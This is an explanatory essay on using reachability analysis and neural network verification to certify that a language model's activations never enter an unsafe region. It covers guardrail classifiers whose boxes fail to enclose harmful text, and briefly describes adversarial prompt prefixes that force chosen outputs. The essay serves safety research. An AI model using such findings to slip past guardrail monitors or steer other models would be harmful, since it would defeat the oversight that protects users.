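# Can reachability analysis certify that an autoregressive model never enters unsafe states?

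## What would such a certificate have to prove?

Reachability analysis is a family of control engineering methods for computing every state a system can reach from given starting states, or every starting state from which it can reach an unsafe one. Engineers have applied it to aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and the flight of small drones, where they want a proof that no disturbance can push the machine into danger. An autoregressive model generates text one token (a short chunk of characters) at a time, appending each new token to its input before computing the next. Nearly all large language models work this way. While such a model runs, it computes many internal vectors, called activations. The open question is whether reachability analysis could prove that none of these vectors ever enters a forbidden region, whatever text the model writes.

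The certificate would have to prove a safety property, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines as the requirement that a program never reaches a bad state. What counts as bad depends on the task. For a factory robot, it may be a speed above some limit. For a language model, it is harder to specify because harm has no natural definition over strings of tokens. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws its unsafe region around the activations of known harmful prompts.

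### How the model produces a token

GPT-2-small, a much-studied model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model turns each input token into an embedding, a vector of 768 learned numbers, adds a vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the result through 12 layers. Each layer adds the output of attention to each token's vector, then adds the output of a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is called a hidden state, and forbidden regions of activations are usually defined in terms of hidden states.

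Attention is the step at which tokens exchange information. For each token, the layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of the token's query with its own key and with each earlier token's key, turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the values. Later tokens get a weight of zero, so a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it.

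From the newest token's last hidden state the model computes one score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and it approaches greedy decoding as τ goes to zero. A proof for one does not apply to the other. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) examined a small model that plans manufacturing steps. One version trained on only 15% of the data scored 100% on its test set, yet it put over 9% of its probability on plans that greedy decoding never selects.

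### Generation as a dynamical system

To apply reachability analysis, one needs a state and a rule that gives the next state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, take the token sequence itself as the state, and each step appends one token, supplied either by the user or by the model. This is correct, but it leaves the activations out of sight. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, uses the key-value cache instead: the keys and values of all tokens so far, in every layer, which software stores anyway to avoid computing them again. Pakniyat proves that the cache is an exact state. Together with the incoming token *w*, it fixes the next cache and the next set of scores, with no need to look back at the text:

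Xₙ₊₁ = φ(Xₙ, w)

The proof relies on the fact that attention gives zero weight to later tokens, which means that appending a token leaves every earlier hidden state unchanged. Each generation step computes one new hidden state per layer and appends the matching keys and values to the cache.

Later tokens don't change the activations of earlier ones, so a verifier has to check only the newest token's activations at each step. For the same reason, no later token can undo a violation. Both points hold while the text fits into the context window, the maximum number of tokens that the model can take in. Once the oldest tokens drop out, the remaining ones no longer have the same text before them, and recomputing their activations gives different values.

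Certification is difficult because the model's state grows with every token. GPT-2-small adds 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers to its cache per token, reaching almost 19 million when its 1,024-token window is full. For larger models, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives 0.33 megabytes per token for Llama-3-70B and 0.52 for the 405-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V2 compresses its keys and values to about 69 kilobytes per token, but its cache still grows. For comparison, *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) puts the practical limit of standard grid-based methods at about five dimensions in total.

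One response is to use a smaller state. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) consider the full cache impractical for safety analysis and keep only the latest token's hidden state at a single layer, which is a vector of fixed size. However, attention also reads the keys and values that this shortcut discards, so two texts that end in the same vector can continue differently. Proving that the reduced state stays safe therefore does not yet prove that the model does.

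### Reachable sets and their approximations

The forward reachable set after *t* steps contains every state the system can be in after *t* steps from a given set of starting states. To compute it for a language model, one starts from the caches of the prompts in question, applies φ with every token the decoding rule permits, collects the resulting states, and repeats. The certificate holds if, at every step it covers, the newest activation in each collected state is outside the forbidden region.

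Reachability analysis can also work backward from a target set. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the system can be in the target set after exactly *t* steps, while the backward reachable tube contains those from which it can be there at any moment within *t* steps. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) illustrate the idea in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* with two aircraft. The target is every pair of positions less than five miles apart, and working backward gives the positions from which such a conflict can follow. A safety certificate needs the tube, because a continuation might take the activations into the forbidden region at the fifth token and out again at the sixth. The six-step backward set can miss the prompt in that case, but the six-step tube includes it.

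"Can" needs care here because control engineers usually have a pilot or a controller in mind. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, a 2023 paper, separates the states that cannot avoid the target, whatever the controller does, from the states that a controller can steer into it. For a language model, sampled tokens take the place of the controller's inputs, so a proof that the model never enters the region has to rule out every prompt from which some permitted continuation leads there. Karnik and Bansal define their tube as the states from which entry is inevitable. Under greedy decoding, and without outside intervention, each prompt has only one future, so the two notions agree. Under sampling they differ, because a prompt with a single bad continuation among a billion lies outside the inevitable tube but still fails the certificate.

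Computing a neural network's exact reachable set is seldom practical, so most methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one and possibly more. Suppose that only two activations matter, and that the states the model can reach all lie on the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest upright box around that line is the unit square. If the forbidden region is a small disc around the point (3, 0), the box misses it, so the line must miss it too, which proves the model safe. If the disc is centered on the corner at (1, 0) instead, the line still misses it and the model is still safe, but the box can't be used to prove this because it overlaps the disc.

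A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it always proves safety when the system is safe. The box is sound but incomplete. Albarghouthi's textbook makes the same distinction between complete methods, which translate a network into constraints for a solver, and approximate methods, which push a simplified set through the network. A sound method may return a box so large that it overlaps every region of interest. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is correct but useless.

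Testing errs in the opposite direction. Each run shows one state the model can reach, and any number of runs gives only part of the reachable set. Spieker and colleagues build a partial map from the more probable continuations. They state that the model can commit any violation found in the map, but that a map without violations doesn't rule them out, because the omitted continuations may contain one.

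### Three claims under one name

Every certificate must prove that, for every start in some set *S* and every permitted continuation of at most *L* tokens, all activations stay outside the forbidden region. *L* is called the horizon. People who say a model "never enters" unsafe states may have quite different choices of *S* and *L* in mind.

The narrowest choice of *S* is a single prompt. The certificate must then cover all continuations *y* of that prompt of length at most *L*. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) describes these continuations as a tree in which every node has one branch per token in the vocabulary. The tree is finite, so in principle one could check every branch. *GenCtrl* (2026) proves that the number of outputs a deterministic model can reach after *L* tokens is at most the vocabulary size raised to the power *L*,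 but for GPT-2's vocabulary and 20 tokens this bound is about 10⁹⁴. The difficulty with a fixed prompt comes from sampling, because under greedy decoding the tree shrinks to one path and the proof consists of running the model once and checking the activations.

A developer who worries about attackers needs a stronger guarantee, one that holds "for all prompts *x* of length at most *k*, and for all continuations *y* of length at most *L*". This is hard to prove even with greedy decoding. Bhargava and colleagues placed up to ten chosen tokens in front of passages from Wikipedia and, with greedy decoding, could make the model produce the true next token at least 97% of the time. They could force any of the 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time, and in some cases four tokens or fewer were enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. Good behaviour on typical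 prompts is thus weak evidence about all prompts. Their search can show only that an output is reachable. When it fails, a better search might still succeed, and a certificate has to rule out that possibility. Checking every input is feasible only in very small settings, such as the manufacturing model that Spieker and colleagues examined, which has 7,840 possible inputs.

Most existing verification tools address a different claim, one about all embeddings *e* in a set around the embeddings of one prompt. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) constructs such a set from synonyms. For each token, it takes the smallest convex shape that contains the embeddings of all the token's synonyms. It then allows every combination of points from these shapes, which avoids listing the synonym combinations one by one. The resulting set is continuous, and almost none of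 its infinitely many points are embeddings of actual text. The claim is therefore stronger than necessary near the chosen prompt, but it does not cover prompts farther away. It neither implies the fixed-prompt claim about long continuations nor follows from it.

The claim also usually covers only a single pass through the network, before the model has generated anything, and Ladner and Althoff's verifiers cannot yet handle even one pass through all the layers. Extending the claim to generated text is difficult too, because different points in the set may lead to different next tokens, and the verifier then has to follow several texts at once. In Ladner and Althoff's test cases, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time.

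Taken literally, "never" means an unbounded horizon, whereas Nazeri and colleagues, Spieker and colleagues, and Karnik and Bansal all fix a maximum length. Pakniyat's analysis shows when that limit is unnecessary. A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible contexts, so a greedy run that does not stop must eventually repeat a whole context and then loop forever. For one prompt under greedy decoding, a verifier can therefore run the model until it either ends its text or repeats a context, and the result holds for all time. This could take very long, because GPT-2-small has around 10⁴⁸¹⁴ contexts and a repetition is guaranteed only within that many steps, although real greedy runs often fall into loops much earlier. If the context may grow without limit, the argument fails and the question can become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

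### Sampling permits every token string

The phrase "permitted continuation" covers more than one might expect. An exponential is never zero, so the softmax formula gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole string is a product of such numbers and is positive too. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, draw attention to an odd consequence. The phrase "Hello, world" can be cut into tokens in hundreds of ways, of which the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, only ever produces one. The model nevertheless gives some probability to all the others, which it never saw in training. (On real hardware a very small probability may round to zero, but that is a poor foundation for a proof.)

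Under ordinary sampling, "no continuation enters the region" means that no token string of the given length does, including gibberish, up to the point where an end-of-text token stops the run. A certificate that the model "never" enters the region must therefore rule out even very unlikely strings. Training and temperature make bad strings rarer, but not impossible. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt, they found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, although both settings permit exactly the same strings. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) argues that sampling can in principle reach every token given enough time, while the chance of any particular long sentence shrinks towards zero.

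The model's token probabilities no longer limit the set of texts, so the proof must be about the activations that the network computes when it reads arbitrary text. A hidden state depends on the tokens and not on who wrote them, so a certificate for a fixed prompt would also cover any text of the same length that an outsider pasted in after the prompt. With an empty prompt, the claim about all continuations is practically the same as the claim about all prompts.

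Decoding rules that remove tokens leave fewer sequences for a certificate to cover. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists the common ones. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, min-p keeps those that reach a set fraction of the top token's probability, and ε-sampling keeps those above a fixed probability. Each rule gives all other tokens a probability of exactly zero. With *k* = 50, the tree for 20 tokens has about 10³⁴ leaves instead of 10⁹⁴.

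That is still far too many to visit, and the rule also complicates the proof because the tokens that survive depend on the scores and hence on the state. The verifier can compute the surviving tokens for a single known text, but for a whole set of states it has to bound how the tokens rank across the set. If it cannot tell whether a token survives, it must keep that token for the proof to be sound. The certificate also depends on the decoding settings, so an operator who later raises *k* or returns to plain sampling allows strings that the proof did not cover.

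## Which activations should be forbidden?

Proving that a system never enters a bad state requires an exact description of the bad states. For the two aircraft, a minimum distance was enough, but nobody has a comparable rule for harmful text. Nazeri and colleagues define harm as a set of responses of at most *L* tokens, and they assume that a response that has turned harmful stays harmful whatever follows. The set is far too large to list, so they rely on an outside judge, such as a fine-tuned language model or a human moderator, to label each response. Reachability analysis can't work from labels on individual strings because it needs a region it can compute with.

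Verifiers of image classifiers usually avoid this problem. They take a labelled photograph, let every pixel change by at most a small amount ε, and prove that the label stays the same. Such changes rarely alter what the picture shows. In text, closeness between token strings is a poor guide to meaning, because inserting the single token "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

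Even for images these neighbourhoods are narrow. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) report that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, verified neighbourhoods of the training images covered none of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls the neighbourhood approach "extremely overfitted". Geng and colleagues argue that writing a proper specification over inputs by hand is no easier than solving the task itself, and they use the network's activations instead. For each digit, they recorded which neurons were consistently on or off across nearly all its training images and used this pattern as the specification. Patterns that a verifier could prove safe from misclassification covered up to 84% of the test images. Stricter patterns admit fewer images of other digits but also miss more images of the intended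 digit. A loose pattern for the digit 0 matched 967 of the 980 test zeros and 20 images of other digits, while the strictest matched 111 zeros and no other digits.

Kezins and colleagues apply the same idea to harmful text. A network that has learned to tell harmful from harmless text should give texts with similar meanings nearby activations, so a simple region of activation space might capture a category that no rule over tokens describes.

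### A box around 10,000 harmful texts

The networks in their study are guardrail classifiers, models that read an exchange between a user and a chatbot and score it for harm. Kezins and colleagues trained three, starting from BERT (an older model for analysing text), GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier summarises the exchange in the last hidden state *x* of a single token and computes the score

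f(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each classifier flags the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The researchers took 10,000 examples of harm from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech. They ran these through each classifier, drew a box around the resulting hidden states, and checked whether the classifier flags every point in the box.

An upright box around a slanted cloud of points is mostly empty, so the method first rotates the axes. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, finds the directions along which the points vary most. The box then runs from the smallest to the largest coordinate along each direction. Rotating the weights *w* in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the rotation introduces no error.

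The lowest score in the box follows from a short formula. If *l* and *u* are the lower and upper bounds on each axis, the smallest value that reaches σ is

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Each coordinate in a box can vary independently, so *z* reaches its minimum, z_min, when every coordinate with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every coordinate with a negative weight is at its upper bound. Because σ increases with *z*, no point in the box scores below σ(z_min). If that score exceeds τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. The computation grows linearly with the number of dimensions and avoids checking each corner of the box, of which there are about 10²³¹ in 768 dimensions.

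Suppose that there are two dimensions, with w = (2, −1), b = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, and that two harmful texts have the activations (1, 1) and (3, 3). Their scores are σ(1.5) = 0.82 and σ(3.5) = 0.97, so the classifier flags both. The upright box around them runs from 1 to 3 on each axis, and

z_min = min(2, 6) + min(−1, −3) + 0.5 = 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5

This gives a score of 0.38 at the corner (1, 3), so the proof fails there, even though neither text is near that corner. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees shrinks the box to the line segment between the two texts. The lowest value of *z* on that segment is 1.5, so the proof succeeds.

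The proof never succeeded on the real classifiers. Kezins and colleagues tried one large box and then several smaller ones around clusters of records. They also tried two thresholds, one that balances missed harm against false alarms and one low enough to catch all 100 harmful records in a test set. In every configuration, for all three models, some point in a box scored below the threshold.

For the single boxes, this result was certain in advance. Each box contains all 10,000 harmful records, so its minimum score cannot be higher than the lowest score among them. That lowest score was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, and the thresholds were never below 0.13. Scoring the records one by one would have exposed the same failures, and the formula would have added information only if every record had passed. The smaller boxes are harder to interpret. The clustering method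 can leave outlying records out of every cluster, so a low-scoring point in a small box may be a real record or a corner with no records in it.

Some of the failures also depend on how "harmful" is defined. In one exchange that the classifiers did not flag, the user lists sexist stereotypes and the reply is about local news articles. The specification was meant to settle questions like whether a guardrail should flag this whole exchange or only the user's half.

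### How much harm the box contains

Kezins and colleagues built the regions from 9,900 harmful records and tested them on another 100 harmful records and 100 harmless ones. Llama's single box contained only 23% of the new harmful activations, while GPT-2's contained 83%. By the researchers' measure, GPT-2's box excluded only 56% of the harmless activations, compared with 89% for Llama's. Splitting Llama's box into smaller ones raised the share of harmful activations contained to at most 28%, while the share of harmless ones excluded fell to about 64%.

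Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads harmful text over a vast and dispersed region. The number of dimensions probably explains much of this result. On any one axis, a new record from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 old ones, and therefore outside the box. If the axes were independent, a new record would stay within bounds on all 4,096 axes of Llama-3.1-8B only 44% of the time, however compact the harmful region was. The same calculation for the 768 axes of GPT-2-small gives 86%, close to the 83% measured. Llama's measured rate is below 44%, and the difference may come from a real spread or from axes that fit the 9,900 records too closely.

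The researchers also tried a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the harmful activations as a weighted sum of multidimensional bell curves. The linear layer turns each curve into a one-dimensional bell curve with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, where μ and Σ are the original curve's centre and covariance matrix. This makes it possible to calculate the share of the curve above the threshold. With the balanced threshold, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. With the lower threshold, it rose to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, but stayed at 80% for Llama because its two thresholds are the same.

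These figures describe the fitted curves, not the share of harmful text that each classifier catches. On the 100 harmful test records, BERT caught 86% at the balanced threshold and Llama caught all of them. Llama's threshold equals the lowest score among those same records, which partly explains its perfect result. Still, a threshold set this way should miss about 1% of further records from the same source, whereas the fitted curves imply that it would miss 20%. This gap is probably due to a poor fit. Llama's curves leave out the correlations among the 4,096 coordinates, because estimating them all takes far more than 10,000 records. The percentages are therefore estimates that depend on the model of the data, and a sound method could not use them as lower bounds.

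### What the proof covers

The calculation covers one linear layer and the function σ. As Kezins and colleagues acknowledge, it takes the hidden state as given, without modeling the transformer that computes it. A counterexample may therefore be a vector that no prompt produces, and they have no way to convert a counterexample back into text. Determining which activations an input can produce is also a hard problem. The low-scoring records show that the classifiers have real gaps, but that evidence comes from running the classifiers on text, not from this calculation.

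Even a successful proof would have shown only that a guardrail raises the alarm everywhere in the harmful region. To certify a generating model, a verifier must show that the model's activations stay out of the harmful region, which requires bounds on all the layers below the last one at every generated token. The verifier also needs a new region, because a box drawn in the guardrail's coordinates has no meaning in another model or at another layer.

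### Two ways for a region to be wrong

Any forbidden region can be wrong in two ways. Harmful text may have activations outside it, as 77% of the new harmful records did with Llama's single box. A certificate can then be correct while the model writes harmful text. The region misses the most when the kind of harm is absent from the examples used to build it, so a region built from hate speech gives no assurance about weapons or self-harm.

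The forbidden region may also contain points that it should not. If harmless text has activations inside it, a model that writes such text can never be certified. Points that no text can produce are less of a problem, because the exact reachable set doesn't include them, but an over-approximation might include them and make the proof fail. Enlarging the region to cover more unsafe activations also brings in more of these unwanted points.

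Casadio and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for regions around sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes for whole sentences, and verified a small classifier that takes these vectors as input. One classifier had to recognise questions like "Are you a robot?", the other medical queries. The usual approach is to put a small cube around each sentence's vector and prove that the classifier gives every point in it the same label. Casadio and colleagues compared such cubes with rotated boxes around a sentence and several altered versions of it, the construction that Kezins and colleagues later adapted. The preprint, *NLP Verification* (2024), gives these results for ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier:

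| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: new variants inside | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: new variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5% | 28.49% |
| Box around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify because they contain almost no other sentences. For medical queries, they contained only 10 of 11,209 new variants, which Casadio and colleagues call "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". The larger cubes contain many more variants, but the proofs mostly fail. Boxes based on altered sentences do better, and training the classifier on the worst points inside them raised the proved share to as much as 46% for robot questions and 83% for medical queries. The comparison is somewhat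 biased towards these boxes because some of the new variants come from the same programs that altered the sentences used to build them.

A proof that all points in a region get the same label can still guarantee the wrong label for some sentences in that region. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to reword a question about whether the user was talking to a human, and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If a verified region held both sentences, the proof would guarantee the wrong label for the second. When they looked for such cases among known sentences, at most 0.09% of the regions contained one, or about three in 3,400. That is reassuring, but the search could find errors only among the sentences they had generated. Two people checked a sample of the rewordings and judged that between 70% and 88% kept their original label, depending on the dataset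 and the judge. Casadio and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever define a perfect embedding, because no algorithm can compute similarity of meaning in general.

The regions of Kezins and colleagues are more closely linked to harm, because they come from labelled examples and a network trained to recognise harm. But the network's mistakes also affect the regions. If the network places a harmful text among harmless ones, the region must either exclude that text or include its harmless neighbours.

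### Learned boundaries and missing context

One can also learn a boundary from safe and unsafe examples together, rather than enclosing known harm. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the safe region as a polytope, the set of activations that satisfy all of *K* linear inequalities. An activation is forbidden if it violates at least one. This form suits a verifier, which can compute the worst case of each inequality over a box using the formula for z_min with maxima in place of minima. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) examines whether flat boundaries are the right choice and finds that two planes are enough in its setting. With so few planes, an activation unlike any in the training data may fall on either side more or less by chance.

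A learned boundary can forbid most legitimate requests on sensitive topics, as an experiment with a single plane shows. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, took the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and scored new requests along the line between the two averages. He set the threshold so that about 95% of a second set of harmful requests would exceed it. On a broad test in five models, a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. He then tried 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. The thresholds caught between 94% and 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of the 70 for one Llama model.

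More flexible classifiers trained on the same examples made the opposite error, catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Much of the problem was that the harmful and harmless requests in the training data also differed in topic. When Schwarz trained on matched pairs instead, he recovered the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in all three models he tested. So the activations contain more information about harm than the first boundary used, and better training examples can improve a forbidden region.

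Activations can't supply facts that are missing from the text. Schwarz treats harm as dependent on the text, the user's intent and the context, including whether the user has permission for the work. A security analyst and a criminal may send the same request about a malicious program. The model computes identical activations for both, so any choice of forbidden region either blocks both requests or allows both.

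## How is a set of activations carried through a network?

Once someone has chosen a forbidden region, a verifier needs an over-approximation of the activations that the network can compute from the permitted inputs. There may be infinitely many inputs, so the verifier can't run the network on each one. With abstract interpretation, a technique developed for checking ordinary software, it instead runs the network once on a description of the whole set of inputs.

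In 1949, as Albarghouthi recounts, Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct by proving a lemma about each instruction and then joining the lemmas. The same style of proof applies to a neural network, which is also a long chain of simple operations: multiplying by learned weights, adding, and applying a few nonlinear functions. The verifier therefore needs a rule for each kind of operation and a guarantee that the rules can be chained.

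### A sound rule for every operation

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, give the condition that each rule must meet. Let *a* be a description, such as a list of lower and upper bounds, and let γ(a) be the set of points that fit it. If *f* is an operation in the network, its rule f♯ turns a description of the inputs into a description of the outputs. The rule is sound if, for every description *a* and every set of inputs *c*,

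c ⊆ γ(a) implies f(c) ⊆ γ(f♯(a))

The new description may contain surplus points, but it may not omit a real output.

Sound rules compose. The description f♯(a) covers every output of *f*, so applying a sound rule g♯ to it covers everything that the next operation *g* can make of those outputs:

g(f(c)) ⊆ γ(g♯(f♯(a)))

The same step works for any number of further operations, so developers can prove each rule once and use it in every network that contains the operation. However, the rule g♯ cannot distinguish surplus points from real ones, so it processes both and usually adds more surplus points.

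Experts normally prove the rules by hand. Singh and colleagues built ProveSound, a program that checks them automatically for networks with any number of layers. ProveSound checks a rule's mathematics but not the code that applies it, so a programming error can still produce a false proof.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for bounding GPT-2's next-token scores. Some of the bounds were wrong in testing. A safety factor of 2 left no wrong bounds in 450 test cases, but it reduced the share of successful proofs at one setting to 40%, from 54% with a factor of 1.5. The method is still not strictly sound, because passing these tests does not prove that the bounds hold in untested cases.

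### Intervals and zonotopes

The simplest description gives each activation a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u*. For a weighted sum plus a constant, which mathematicians call an affine map, the lower bound is the formula for z_min from the guardrail study, and the upper bound uses maxima instead of minima. The most common nonlinear function in the verification literature is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

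ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Its interval rule turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

Intervals take little compute to propagate, but they don't record how activations relate to each other. For example, if *x* is between −1 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0. The interval rule treats the two copies of *x* as independent, so it returns [−2, 2], the range from −1 − 1 to 1 − (−1). This matters for transformers because every layer adds to a token's vector an output computed from that same vector, so the two terms of the sum are closely related.

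A zonotope keeps track of such relations. It describes a vector of activations as a centre *c* plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each scaled by its own variable:

x = c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + g_kε_k, with every εᵢ between −1 and 1

Activations that depend on the same εᵢ change together. In the example, *x* is ε₁, so x − x = ε₁ − ε₁ = 0. The smallest upright box containing the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is the whole unit square, but a zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and one generator, (0.5, 0.5), represents the line exactly. An affine map turns a zonotope into another zonotope with no approximation, which is computed by applying the weights to the centre and each generator, then adding the constant to the centre.

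ReLU is harder because its graph has a bend at zero. If the input range lies entirely on one side of zero, the rule is exact: it either copies the input or returns 0. If the range [l, u] contains zero in its interior, the rule encloses the bent graph in a sloping strip and adds a new variable for the position within the strip:

ReLU(z) → λz + μ + με_new, where λ = u / (u − l) and μ = −ul / (2(u − l))

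For *z* between −1 and 1, this gives 0.5z + 0.25 ± 0.25. Since 0.5z ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, the whole expression ranges from −0.5 to 1. ReLU's true range here is [0, 1], so the zonotope contains every value ReLU can return, but also includes negative values that it never returns.

The interval rule gives the exact range of ReLU(*z*), so the zonotope is worse at this step. The zonotope does better when a later operation combines the result with *z* again. For example, the true range of ReLU(*z*) − *z* is [0, 1]. Subtracting the intervals gives [0, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−1, 2], while the zonotope gives −0.5*z* + 0.25 ± 0.25, which lies in [−0.5, 1].

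Keeping track of these relations takes memory, because every ReLU neuron whose input range contains zero adds a generator. GPT-2-small has 3,072 neurons in the feed-forward part of each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 per token. They use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU but curved almost everywhere, so nearly all of them would add a generator. Tools can merge small generators to save memory, but this loses some of the relations. Attention also needs its own rules, because it multiplies activations by one another.

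### Linear bounds

CROWN, from 2018, and the closely related DeepPoly, from 2019, work with linear bounds. For each neuron *n* they store a numerical range and two linear expressions, L and U, in terms of earlier neurons, such that L ≤ n ≤ U. For an affine map, both expressions are the map itself. For a ReLU whose input range contains zero, the version of DeepPoly that Singh and colleagues describe uses

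0 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The upper bound is the straight line that meets the graph of ReLU at both ends of the range.

The method substitutes numbers into these expressions only at the end, so terms that refer to the same input can cancel first. To find the lowest value of an output, it writes the output as a weighted sum of neurons in the layer below. It then replaces each neuron with its lower expression if the weight is positive and its upper expression if the weight is negative. It repeats this step layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain, then inserts the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. To find the highest value of the output, it reverses these choices.

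For *y* = ReLU(*x*) − *x* with *x* between −1 and 1, the upper line 0.5*x* + 0.5 gives *y* ≤ 0.5 − 0.5*x*, which is at most 1. With 0 as the lower line, *y* ≥ −*x*, which can be as low as −1. Any line α*x* with α between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound on ReLU(*x*). Choosing α = 1 raises the lower bound on *y* to *x* − *x* = 0, so the computed range matches the true range, [0, 1].

α-CROWN exploits this freedom by adjusting the slopes with gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. It may choose different slopes for each quantity it has to bound. Because every slope in the allowed range gives a true bound, a poor choice can make the proof fail but can never make it wrong. The methods compare as follows for *x* between −1 and 1:

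| Method | x − x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x) − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Intervals | [−2, 2] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| Zonotope | 0 | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 | 0 | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The upper line for each ReLU depends on that neuron's own range, so the verifier has to do the substitution for the neurons in every layer, not just for the output. Going back to the inputs each time gives tight bounds but takes a lot of computation in deep networks. Singh and colleagues note that a tool can stop at an earlier layer and use numeric bounds there, which is faster but less precise.

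### The limit on treating neurons one at a time

The best slopes gave an exact answer for a single neuron, but they can't do so in general. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1, and

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The largest possible value of *y* is 2. Each ReLU has an input between −2 and 2, so its upper line is half the input plus 1. Adding the two lines gives *y* ≤ x₁ + 2, so the upper bound is 3. Adjusting the slopes doesn't help because the calculation uses only the upper lines, and neither line can be lowered without excluding values its neuron can take. The bound is too high because each line allows for values that its neuron could take on its own, but the two neurons can't take such values at the same time.

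In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues put the existing methods that relax neurons separately into one framework and asked how good the best possible bound of this kind could be. Computing that bound for networks that classify small images took more than 22 years of processor time. The bound closed little of the gap between what existing verifiers could prove and what attacks could achieve, so better tuning within the framework was unlikely to help much.

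The barrier applies to methods that treat each neuron separately, so one way around it is to add constraints that involve several neurons at once. In the example, y ≤ x₁ + 1 holds for all permitted inputs and gives the exact maximum of 2. These constraints are called cutting planes because they cut surplus points off the set. GCP-CROWN (2022) builds general cutting planes into linear bound propagation, and BICCOS (2024) derives new ones from cases the verifier has already ruled out.

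### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound is another way around the barrier. When the bounds are too loose to decide whether a property holds, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It can divide the range of an input, or it can assume that a neuron's input is positive in one case and negative in the other, which gives each case an exact rule for that ReLU. The property holds if the verifier proves it in every case, and the verifier can split any undecided case again.

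In the two-neuron example, splitting only the first neuron leaves the bound at 3 where x₁ + x₂ is positive. Splitting both neurons gives four cases, and *y* cannot exceed 2 in any of them. A network with *k* undecided neurons can require 2ᵏ cases, so the worst-case running time is exponential. For ReLU networks, the procedure is complete given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, because it eventually reaches cases in which every neuron is linear. GELU and softmax have no straight pieces, so splitting their ranges narrows the gap but never removes it.

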